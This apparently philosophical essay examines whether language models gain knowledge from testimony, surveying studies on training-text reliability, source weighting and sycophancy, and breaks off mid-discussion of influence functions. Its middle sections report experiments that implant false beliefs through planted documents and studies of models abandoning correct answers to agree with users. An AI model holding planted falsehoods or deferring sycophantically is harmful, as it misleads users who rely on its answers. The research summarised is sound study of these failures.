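A model may learn a fact and still be unable to produce it in response to some kinds of question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), the test facts appeared in training only as plain statements, and the model never produced them when the request took the form of a list. When the researchers wrote 5% of the facts in request forms, leaving out the test facts, the success rate on lists rose to 38%, and with 20% it rose to 74%. Writing the same 5% as reworded statements had almost no effect.

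So a model trained on many copies of one sentence may be like the person who memorised the shapes in the diary. But Hume's date appears in biographies, timelines and quiz questions, in many wordings, and a capable model can use it as well as repeat it. The belief probably rests on the content of those sources. I am less confident about an obscure fact that appears in the training text only in copies of a single page.

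### The propagandist's library

Suppose a learner grows up in a library stocked by a propagandist, where the books all make the same false claims about the government's achievements. However carefully she reads, she won't gain knowledge of the government's record. The same books may give Hume's date correctly because the propagandist did not care about it. If he could not easily have had a reason to change it, her belief about the date is safe, and she may know it. But if he had altered most dates at random and missed this one, she would be right only by luck.

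Such a library can mislead a model trained on it because training responds to how often the text makes a claim, which can differ from how reliable the claim is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a reader starts with no view, and any one source is right 80% of the time. If one source gives an answer, the odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1. If three sources reached it independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the other, the odds are still 4 to 1. Training on the three pages makes the model more likely to give that answer in either case.

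Often this does no harm, because many people write about well-known facts and some of them check. But popular misconceptions also appear often. Developers can remove duplicate pages, which Chang and colleagues found makes models forget less, though this doesn't remove the same mistake when it is worded differently. Varied wording helps a model use what it learns, so a model is likely to learn an error well if many writers have rephrased it.

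Might training nevertheless favour the truth when true and false claims are equally common? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 0.5. Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, which exaggerates any preference for truth. If errors can take ten forms, a model that has learned only how often errors occur gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct answer then wins every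 comparison, although the model has no preference for it.

By the stricter measure, with random errors, correct answers had a 59% share in the largest model of the main experiment, which had 86 million weights. Smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, the correct answers' share stayed below 50% at every model size, ranging from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes this to the false answers being slightly shorter. With one false rule of a different design, correct answers had the larger share by a few points in the largest model, and Krestnikov has not established why.

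These models were tiny and mostly learned school mathematics. A large model has far more background knowledge that a false rule could contradict, and Slocum and colleagues found blatant falsehoods harder to implant than plausible ones. Still, training is probably less likely to filter out propaganda that is consistent and avoids obvious absurdities than propaganda with careless mistakes. We therefore have to judge the reliability of a model's sources subject by subject. The sources were almost certainly reliable on the date of a famous philosopher's death, for example.

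### Small children and defeaters

Lackey argues that if small children's trust in their parents is a problem for reductionism, it is a problem for anti-reductionism too, because of the condition about defeaters. Defeaters are usually doubts or beliefs that the hearer either has or ought to have, given her evidence. A child too young to weigh reasons for trusting someone is also too young to weigh reasons against it. She meets the condition only trivially, because she isn't capable of doubts and it would be odd to say that she ought to have some. Lackey concludes that the abilities of small children do not favour either theory.

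If the child can meet the condition trivially, so can a model that absorbs everything. If the condition requires a real ability to respond to defeaters, we need evidence that the model has this ability before we can use anti-reductionism to credit it with knowledge from testimony. Either way, anyone who argues that a model cannot know things from testimony because it has no reasons to trust its sources must also explain how a two-year-old can.

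One argument that children can still gain knowledge from testimony is that the adults around them do some of the monitoring, by keeping liars away and correcting mistakes. The developers who select and filter the training text could do the same for a model. But then whether the model's beliefs count as knowledge depends on how well the developers do this, and in the worst case the developers are themselves the propagandist.

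Real children are also less credulous than the philosophers' example. According to *Entitled to trust philosophical frameworks and evidence from children*, they tend to trust what people tell them, but from an early age they respond to signs of unreliability, including inaccuracy in the message and characteristics of the speaker. Researchers have looked for sensitivity to both kinds of sign in how models learn from training text.

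### Learning which sources to trust

In an early test in 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The two sources disagreed about what every chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source attached, which agreed with one source or the other. Each source's reliability was the proportion of these unsourced descriptions that agreed with it. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

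| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 50% neither source was better, and 60% is not far from chance, given how much the results varied between training runs. In the other conditions the model nearly always followed TechNews. That is the best policy even at 75%, because when two sources conflict, a reader should always choose the more reliable one. However, the test only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers tested source reliability and also required the model to act as the chatbot, their early results were inconclusive.

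In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's record could change how a model later learned from it. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that one line of training text might state that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. The training text also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers fitted the person named in the definition if it came from the reliable source, but never if it came from the unreliable one.

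In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on new definitions from both sources, with no questions to show which were right. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them. The effect was small, but it recurred in several model families and was stronger in larger models. Since the sources' names were random strings, only their record in the first stage could account for it. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training, with no special procedure, had changed how the model learned. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those from the reliable source.

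A partial explanation is that, after the first stage, the change in weights that helps a model predict a definition from the reliable source points in a more similar direction to the change that helps it answer questions about that alias. Learning the definition therefore also improves the answers. It is unclear why training has this effect, and the data were artificial. On one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen before than from the one that had proved reliable, and this result is unexplained.

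The experiment also matters for defeaters, because in its main version a probe could not tell from the model's activations which source had defined an alias. So the model probably doesn't look up who said something when it answers. Its trust seems to have affected what it learned during training, but left no record that it could consult later. People forget their sources too, and may still know what they learned. But someone who finds out that a newspaper invented its stories can sometimes remember which of her beliefs came from it and give them up. A model with no record of its sources would find this hard.

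Later tests with more realistic documents are less encouraging. In the 2025 implanted-fact experiments, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the false documents to attribute their claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

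They also put warnings at the top of every document. One warning stated that somebody had planted the document to make language models believe something false, and a longer version listed the false parts. Another called it a "fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily spotted the warning. The model had the evidence in its training text and could recognise it when asked, but believed those claims anyway. A human reader in that position clearly ought to have doubted the claims, and she would not have known one of them even if it had turned out to be true.

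One method did stop the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claims were true, along with a statement that they were false. Without that instruction, the trained model no longer affirmed the claims. The researchers suggest that training had strengthened the model's role-playing without changing its ordinary answers.

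It is unclear how to reconcile these results with implicit meta-learning. The model could learn from the artificial sources' track records, but nothing in the same training showed how reliable the warnings were. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents per fact, and that much repetition could outweigh a modest preference for better sources. Krestnikov's experiments don't settle the matter, because none of the wrong solutions were labeled. Source credibility has also proved a weak influence when the information is in the model's context. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models responded more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating what less credible sources said was enough to reverse models' preference for institutional ones.

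On this evidence, models in training respond to messages that clash with what they have already learned, but only weakly to signs that a source is bad. Small children respond to both. The weakness may not matter for Hume's date, because hardly any source gives a reason to doubt it. An anti-reductionist who requires only that there be no undefeated defeaters can accept the premise, but one who requires the hearer to be alert to defeaters has good reason to hesitate.

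### Positive reasons

A reductionist will ask what grounds the model had for trusting any source. The models in the implicit meta-learning experiments had something like the experience that Hume thought trust should rest on, since one source's statements had turned out better than the other's. A model's inability to describe this record need not matter, because Fricker allows a hearer's assessment of a speaker to be largely unconscious. But the statements "turned out better" only by agreeing with other text, so all the reasons available to a model trained only on text rest on testimony. Such a model can compare a railway timetable with other people's reports of trains, but it can't go to the station and watch for the train, as a person can.

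Training on tasks with checkable answers is a partial exception. If a programming manual describes a command correctly, code that follows the manual will pass its tests, and the model's weights will change accordingly. This might give the model grounds, independent of anybody's word, for trusting programming manuals, but it would give no such grounds for trusting biographies of Hume.

Reductionists could make an exception for models, as some do for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fricker with the view that adults need positive reasons but developing children do not. The exemption seems reasonable for a learner who will later be able to review what she took on trust. A model that keeps little record of where its beliefs came from would struggle to do that. Lackey's hybrid view requires much weaker reasons than reductionism does, but it still requires some that do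 not rest on testimony. It is therefore not clear that a model trained only on text would satisfy her view either.

### Inherited and live correction

A propagandist's library and an honest one can affect a model in the same way, since both supply text that shapes its weights. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the idea of *answerability* to explain why the honest library is better. An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the output and the facts can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws.

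Causal descent requires only that the training text helped produce the answer, so a model trained on propaganda has it too. Inherited answerability, which Reynolds calls derivative, also requires that people corrected their claims against the facts and that the effects of those corrections survived into the trained model. If an early biography misprinted Hume's date, later writers compared it with the letters, and most of the training text now has the right day, the model benefits from a check that other people made. Propagandists also revise their texts, but according to what persuades people or pleases the party, and a model can inherit those revisions just as faithfully.

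Live answerability requires a way for a *new* mismatch to affect the answer now. Suppose a scholar proves tomorrow that Black misdated his letter and that Hume died on the 24th. The discovery cannot affect a model whose training is over unless something else supplies it. Reynolds therefore assesses the whole arrangement of model, documents, tools and human reviewers. The arrangement can correct itself only if it meets five conditions, applied here to a model with a search engine.

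1. Information about the facts reaches the arrangement. The search has to return the scholar's article.
2. The arrangement can detect the mismatch between the article and the date the model would otherwise have given.
3. The check is sufficiently independent of the original error. A web page copied from the old biographies would only repeat it.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing, in this case the day and not the year.
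5. The arrangement can make the change in time, and the change is an improvement.

The five conditions can hold to different degrees, but all must hold to some degree along one connected path. For example, a warning corrects nothing if everybody ignores it. A correction may also be short-lived. If the student tells the model about the scholar's article, the model may give the right date for the rest of that conversation but the old date to the next person who asks. Training with checkable answers meets all five conditions while it is running, provided the checks are good enough, but once it ends the model keeps only the results.

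Reynolds predicts that a model working from its weights alone should do well where text is plentiful and stable, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and exact quotations. Training should preserve general patterns better than who said what, which fits the probe's failure to recover the source of an alias. These are mostly predictions. Reynolds proposes experiments to test whether the scheme predicts performance better than simpler accounts, but has so far tried the method of comparison only on simulated data.

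Causal descent by itself satisfies no theory of testimonial knowledge, because it shows at most that the belief came from what the sources said, which is equally true in the case of the propagandist's library. Inherited answerability can support the premise that the sources were reliable, though a field may correct some of its errors and still get a great deal wrong. If answerability does make the sources reliable, and the model has no reason for doubt, the belief satisfies anti-reductionism as Lackey states it. The model's belief about Hume's date very likely meets that standard.

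Live correction can provide the alertness to defeaters that stricter anti-reductionists want. It can also help with reductionism when the model runs a program or reads an instrument, because the result can be a reason that does not rest on what anybody said. A search engine only brings in more testimony. None of this satisfies the assurance view, since the writers of the training text did not give the model their word. Reynolds, too, denies that a text-trained model is a normal hearer, and holds that it inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a participant.

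## How models weigh the sources in front of them

A model retains little information about who said what in its training text, but a document in its context usually comes with its source identified. The model can then show source discernment, as a good hearer does, by changing its view more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. To test for this, we need some idea of how much a source should change the mind of a hearer who already has an opinion.

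### How far a source should move a hearer

Suppose a quiz offers ten dates for Hume's death. A model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 25 August, 0.05 to 26 August, and the rest to the other eight dates. A source then says Hume died on 26 August. Let *r* be the proportion of such questions the source gets right, and suppose when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong dates.

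If Hume died on the 26th, the source would say so with probability *r*. If he died on any other day, it would say "26 August" with probability (1 − *r*)/9. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives 26 August a new probability of

0.05*r* / (0.05*r* + 0.95(1 − *r*)/9).

| How often the source is right | New probability of 26 August | New probability of 25 August |
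|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The model should switch to 26 August if the source is right 90% of the time and keep its own answer if the source is right 50% of the time. The threshold is about 57%. A source that is right 10% of the time does no better than guessing among ten dates, so it should not change the model's confidence in any of them. With *K* possible dates, a report from a source that is right a fraction *r* of the time multiplies the odds of the date it names by (*K* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 81 for the best source in the table.

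Hume did die on the 25th, so a model that switched would end up with a false belief, even though it had responded correctly to its evidence. The result also depends on which mistakes the source tends to make. Black's letter is dated 26 August, so a careless writer is especially likely to give that date. If half of the source's mistakes were "26 August", then even a source with 90% accuracy would raise the probability of that date only to about 0.49.

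A hearer can also give a source no weight. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, with help from a simulated reporter who told the truth 80% of the time. Such a report can multiply the odds by at most four. The researchers did not tell the model how reliable the reporter was, and in some sessions it treated the report as no better than a coin toss.

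### Real news outlets

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze et al.) tests whether models weigh real news outlets by their reliability, starting from three rules it calls axioms.

1. *Source discernment.* A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
2. *Truth discernment.* It should change its answer more when the new claim is closer to the truth than its own answer was.
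3. *Correct defence.* If its answer is right, it should keep it when a source contradicts it.

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most endorsed all three rules and said they would trust a model less if it broke them. Whether a model follows the second and third rules depends on what is true, which it cannot look up, so it could break them through bad luck. A hearer can follow the first rule using only what it knows about its sources.

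The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named outlet gave a certain figure and asked for its current estimate. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 outlets came in equal numbers from six groups, one for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores drew on several existing sets of ratings.

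Ashkinaze and colleagues measured source discernment as the rank correlation between an outlet's reliability and how much the model changed its answer. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the changes follow the order of reliability perfectly. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two outlets made the same claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, though both effects were tiny, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

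Larger and newer models did better on the other two rules. GPT-5, for example, kept 92% of its correct answers when contradicted, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the larger and newer models were no better at source discernment. More general knowledge can help a model recognize an implausible figure, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge about that outlet, which training may not supply.

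Models lack some information about which outlets are reliable, but they also underuse the information they have. In one version of the test, the prompt asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability before answering again, and to change its answer more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores, so the ratings contained some information about which outlets were reliable. But despite the instruction, the models' changes of answer correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings.

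This prompt improved source discernment, but only to about 0.09. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also improved it, but made models change their answers too much, including correct ones. Asking a model to check whether its first answer was right helped it keep correct answers, and asking it to reason step by step improved its truth discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to systems that search the web, since they cost almost nothing.

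To address the possible objection that the models were right to discount a user's "this newspaper said so" as hearsay, the researchers repeated the test on two smaller models. They told the models either that a web search had verified the attribution or that the claim was a retrieved snippet, but source discernment did not improve.

Two features of the design probably make the scores look worse than they should. Models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of all trials, and when a model ignores both outlets in a comparison, the result counts as a tie, which pulls the score towards 50%. An outlet's general reliability is also weak evidence of whether it would report Angola's pupil-teacher ratio correctly, so even an ideal hearer might treat many outlets alike. But neither feature explains why popularity has more influence than reliability.

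### Users, experts and tools

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe or want. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers a different account for factual questions. On this account, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in their context, which is generally useful, but they are sycophantic when they give the user's word more weight than it deserves.

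Researchers tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. They chose questions a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, always the one another model had found most plausible. Then they varied who endorsed it. Every source they tried led models to abandon some correct answers, but a professor, a textbook or several sources in agreement did so far more often than the user did. The user had more influence than an unnamed third party.

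An answer from a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. Most models were nearly as willing to follow a user who said the tool had returned that answer. A careful hearer would distinguish the two, since the user might have misread or invented the result.

In another test, the prompt described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted the source's wrong answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. With ten options, even a source that is right 20% of the time beats guessing, so the models moved in the right direction under Bayes' theorem. It is unclear whether they moved by the right amount, because that depends on how sure they were beforehand. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that abandoned their own answer usually followed the source.

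A model might still agree with the user to please him, without having revised its view. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. They also checked that models understood these instructions, using a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the message. These results are good evidence that the models weren't deliberately agreeing to please the user. They don't show how the tendency arose, because training on human ratings could have taught models to overvalue users' claims in every setting.

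Experiments on much smaller models are less reassuring about stated accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models with two or three billion weights four-option questions and added that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was the answer. All three hints made the models more likely to choose that option. The professor's hint had the largest effect, and the friend's and the dog's had almost identical effects.

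The two models in this test were also told how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is guessing and should have no effect. A source that is right less often should make its option less likely, and one that is never right rules its option out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. They could respond to negative information, since "the answer is not (X)" moved them the right way. Even an openly malicious source pulled them slightly towards its answer, and explicit warnings reduced the effect without removing it. It is uncertain whether frontier models share this fault, because Shapira and colleagues did not test a source that was no better than chance.

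### The cost of resisting users

If sycophancy is a form of updating, then a model that resists users may also resist correction. To find out, Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
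|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was less discerning than Sonnet 5 in this comparison because it treated a trustworthy source almost as sceptically as a user with no evidence, though it looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone. Sonnet 5 followed a trustworthy source 98% of the time, which may be reasonable, but it also followed an unsupported user 78% of the time, which is not. Opus 5 may have been surer of its first answers, which would make it less likely to change them when contradicted. To allow for this, Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models, for instance through instructions that mentioned only the user. The models then adopted fewer answers from trustworthy sources as well, and this decline was closely correlated with the decline in sycophancy.

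They looked for a cause inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely, and they excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions. They then set the chosen weights to zero. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, and general abilities hardly changed. But the models also responded less to reliable sources. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, where an answer with probability *p* has log-odds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

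| Model | Suggestion | Shift before removal | Shift after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | User endorses a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reliable source endorses the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A log-odds shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by nearly 270. On a four-option question, that would be the right response to someone who is correct about 99% of the time, but Llama gave this much weight to a user who offered no support. The removal weakened good correction more than sycophancy in Llama, while the reverse was true in Qwen. The trade-off is therefore real but varies between models, and a better method might separate the two behaviours.

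Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights it found were also in the original set. By comparison, repeating the original search with fresh examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and updating on reliable sources evidently share some mechanisms but not all. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem.

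Developers who want to reduce sycophancy therefore need to measure both behaviours. A model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score on many sycophancy tests, but nobody could correct it.

### Sources that contradict each other

A search often returns pages that disagree, and the model must choose between them. Schuster and colleagues studied this choice with invented facts and invented sources, so that prior knowledge and the reputations of real newspapers could not affect the result. The two documents in each of their 7,440 pairs described the same fictional person, building or event but differed on one detail. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attached sources to the two documents, and presented each pair in both orders.

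Most of the 13 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, consistent with the popularity effect that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models usually expressed a stronger preference in the same direction. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, the stated preference was the opposite of the one they had acted on.

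The repetition experiments tested whether models could count sources correctly. One government document contradicted social media users, and the researchers presented the users' side in three ways.

- Two different users supported the claim in two separate, identical tables. This moved the models about 34 percentage points towards the claim.
- Two different users supported it, but their names appeared together above a single table. The shift was only about 6 points.
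- The same user's table appeared twice. The shift was about 30 points.

Repeating a statement adds evidence only when the repetition comes from a second, independent witness. Yet the models responded strongly to a second copy of the same statement and weakly to a second witness whose testimony was not printed separately. Training on repeated text has a similar effect, but during training the model has no list of witnesses to consult, whereas here it was given their names.

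Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped too little. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and combining this with an instruction about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving most of the model's original preferences between sources.

Such preferences also affect what models do when they act for users. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources can completely override the content of an item, and that simple prompts often fail to correct this. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models that search for items on a user's behalf and found that they favoured some sources even when the items met the same requirements. Supplying missing information reduced the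 preference, as did prompting the models to reconsider their assumptions about sources. This suggests that the preference is partly a guess about facts the model lacks. Such a guess can be reasonable, as when a buyer who knows nothing else about two kettles chooses the familiar brand.

Wording matters too, even when it carries no information about reliability. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false claims in 19 styles to 16 small and medium-sized models. As one would hope, appeals to authority were among the more persuasive styles and expressions of doubt among the less persuasive. But the more persuasive styles also included commands to remember the claim and sentences worded as if for a small child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally harder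 to persuade.

### How far a good record extends

Fricker's definition of trustworthiness concerns a speaker's competence about a *particular* statement, and a good record on one subject may be weak evidence of competence on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether six models limit their trust by subject in this way. The prompt described an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week. A log of twenty weeks showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10, which is no better than chance for a forecast with two outcomes. One of them then endorsed an explanation of a local event, such as that a summer fever was caused by the goat pens by the river, or by spirits from the burial ground.

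The figures below show how much more each model believed a claim, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
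| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the forecaster's record to judge new forecasts, and five also used it to judge explanations by natural causes. It barely affected how they judged spiritual explanations. This may be because the models gave those explanations almost no credence to begin with, and an endorsement from a fairly good forecaster cannot make such an unlikely claim much more credible. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as lifelong villagers in a world where spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations closed for Qwen but remained in the other four models that had applied the record to natural causes. Those four seem to have treated a record on rivers as irrelevant to spirits, although they may have been acting out what they supposed a villager would think.

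The forecaster's explanation of his success also mattered. With the same log, every model gave his record less weight on questions about natural causes when he said a river spirit told him the levels than when he said he read a marked post.

Guan compared models with people in two further experiments. People give vague New Age statements more credence when they come from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons, but most switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements as equally empty ones in the vocabulary of physics. When a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery", people lost confidence in both religious and scientific beliefs. Models role-playing those same people lost confidence in the scientific beliefs but hardly at all in the religious ones.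 So models do respond to who is speaking about what, but partly by matching speakers to the language expected of them, which has little to do with whether the speakers are right.

### Stated accuracy and real outlets

Models respond to a source's accuracy in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, and to a forecaster's record in Guan's, but barely to the reliability of real outlets. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

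The most important difference between these studies is probably how much the model had to infer. A prompt that includes "correct 90% of the time" gives the model the source's reliability and draws attention to it. Given only a newspaper's name, the model has to recall information about the newspaper, estimate its reliability, and apply the estimate without being asked. Ashkinaze and colleagues found losses both in making the estimate and in applying it. Schuster and colleagues did find clear preferences between sources without stating how accurate they were, but they showed models two labelled sources side by side, and "government agency" against "social media user" is an easier contrast than one obscure newspaper against another.

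The differences in reliability were also much larger in the stated-accuracy test. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 81, and one that is right 20% of the time by 2.25. If a good newspaper gets a statistic right 90% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time, the multipliers are 81 and 36, so treating the two newspapers alike would be a much smaller mistake than treating the first two sources alike. The models were also different. The newest model Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which is older than all four models in Shapira and colleagues' main experiments. But newer models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' sample were no better at source discernment, so age alone is unlikely to explain the contrast.

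An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same models the same claims with the outlet's name, with its accuracy as a percentage, or with both. If models weighed sources better when given the percentage, the problem would be in how they recall or apply knowledge about sources. Developers could then fix part of the problem by looking up outlets' accuracy ratings and adding them to the context.

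### Reductionist and anti-reductionist standards

Reductionists hold that a hearer should believe a source *because* she has good reason to think it reliable. In the experiments with real outlets, the models' ratings show that they had some such reasons, but those reasons barely affected what they believed. A person who knows that a newspaper is careless and believes it anyway gains no justification from that knowledge. By this standard, a model that accepts a claim from a reliable outlet usually lacks justification, because it would have accepted the same claim from an unreliable one.

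The stated-accuracy results are more favourable because the reason does influence the belief there. But the model's only evidence that the source is right 90% of the time is the prompt, so most reductionists would object that this reason is itself testimony. Guan's log has the form Hume wanted, a list of reports compared with what happened, but somebody supplied that text too. A model that kept its own log comparing a search engine's results with the output of programs it had run would come closer to meeting the reductionists' demand.

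Anti-reductionists say a model may accept testimony as long as it has no undefeated reason for doubt. In most of these experiments, the model's own contrary answer was a reason for doubt. If that answer was well founded, a user's bare assertion was not enough to overturn it, and Sonnet 5 often broke even this lenient rule. The small models that followed a source with a stated accuracy of zero broke it more clearly, because the prompt itself included the reason for doubt.

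When a trustworthy source contradicts a model, the source's testimony may also be a defeater for the model's belief. A model that is slow to respond to anyone will keep beliefs it should give up, so Opus 5's resistance to users doesn't prove that it would satisfy the anti-reductionists who want hearers to be alert to defeaters.

A hearer who accepts a claim must also be ready to give it up later, and her current answer doesn't show how ready she is. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about how often a coin lands heads, then showed them more tosses. They measured how many new tosses counted as much as the earlier belief. For an ideal hearer, a list of 64 tosses and a summary of that list both count as 64 tosses. Across nine models, the list counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as between 9 and 151. When a source just told a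 model the rate, the result depended on how the question was worded. Under one wording, no number of new tosses changed the answer, and under another with the same correct answer, the source's word counted as 54 tosses.

When models first wrote out the counts, the discrepancy between the list and the summary largely disappeared, and 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Writing out a reliability rating before answering also helped with real outlets, though much less. Models apparently weigh evidence better after stating how strong it is. This gives anti-reductionists a practical reason to ask for some explicit assessment, even though their theory does not require it.

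## Citations, retrieval and tracing a claim to its source

A person can judge how reliable a source is only if she knows which source it is, and a language model retains little information about who wrote its training text. How much this matters depends partly on whether a person can know something from testimony without knowing who told her.

### Forgotten sources

Most people who know that the French Revolution began in 1789 could not say where they learned it. If knowledge required them to name a source, they would know very little history. Lackey's statement of anti-reductionism requires the hearer to base her belief on what somebody said, but not to remember who said it. The case is harder for reductionists, because someone who has forgotten her source has usually forgotten her reasons for trusting it too. They can reply that those reasons justified the belief when she formed it, and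 that memory preserves the justification. On the assurance view, she must have believed a person and not just a sentence, but perhaps she can later forget who it was.

What she does lose is the ability to withdraw the right beliefs if the source turns out to be bad. Suppose a woman has learned 1,000 dates, 100 of them from an almanac and the rest from books that are right 98% of the time. She then discovers that the almanac got 60 of its 100 dates wrong. If she remembers which dates came from it, she can drop those and keep the other 900 with as much confidence as before. If she doesn't remember, all she can work out is the average accuracy of the whole collection:

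(900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.922.

She should now be about 92% confident of each date, including Hume's, which she may have read in an excellent biography. The news about the almanac is now a weak defeater for everything she learned. If knowledge requires more than 92% confidence, she no longer knows even the dates she read in good books.

A model is in her position if its developers discover that part of its training text was unreliable. Researchers have tried to restore the missing record by searching the training text afterwards, training models to name their sources, and having models answer from retrieved documents.

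### Searching the training text

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would have differed if one document had been left out of its training data. Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so the method makes the estimate from the finished model.

1. Compute the gradient of the answer, say "Hume died on 25 August 1776". This is a list with one number for each weight, showing how quickly the answer would become more or less probable if that weight changed.
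2. Compute the gradient of a training page in the same way. It shows which weights the page pushed on during training, and in which direction.
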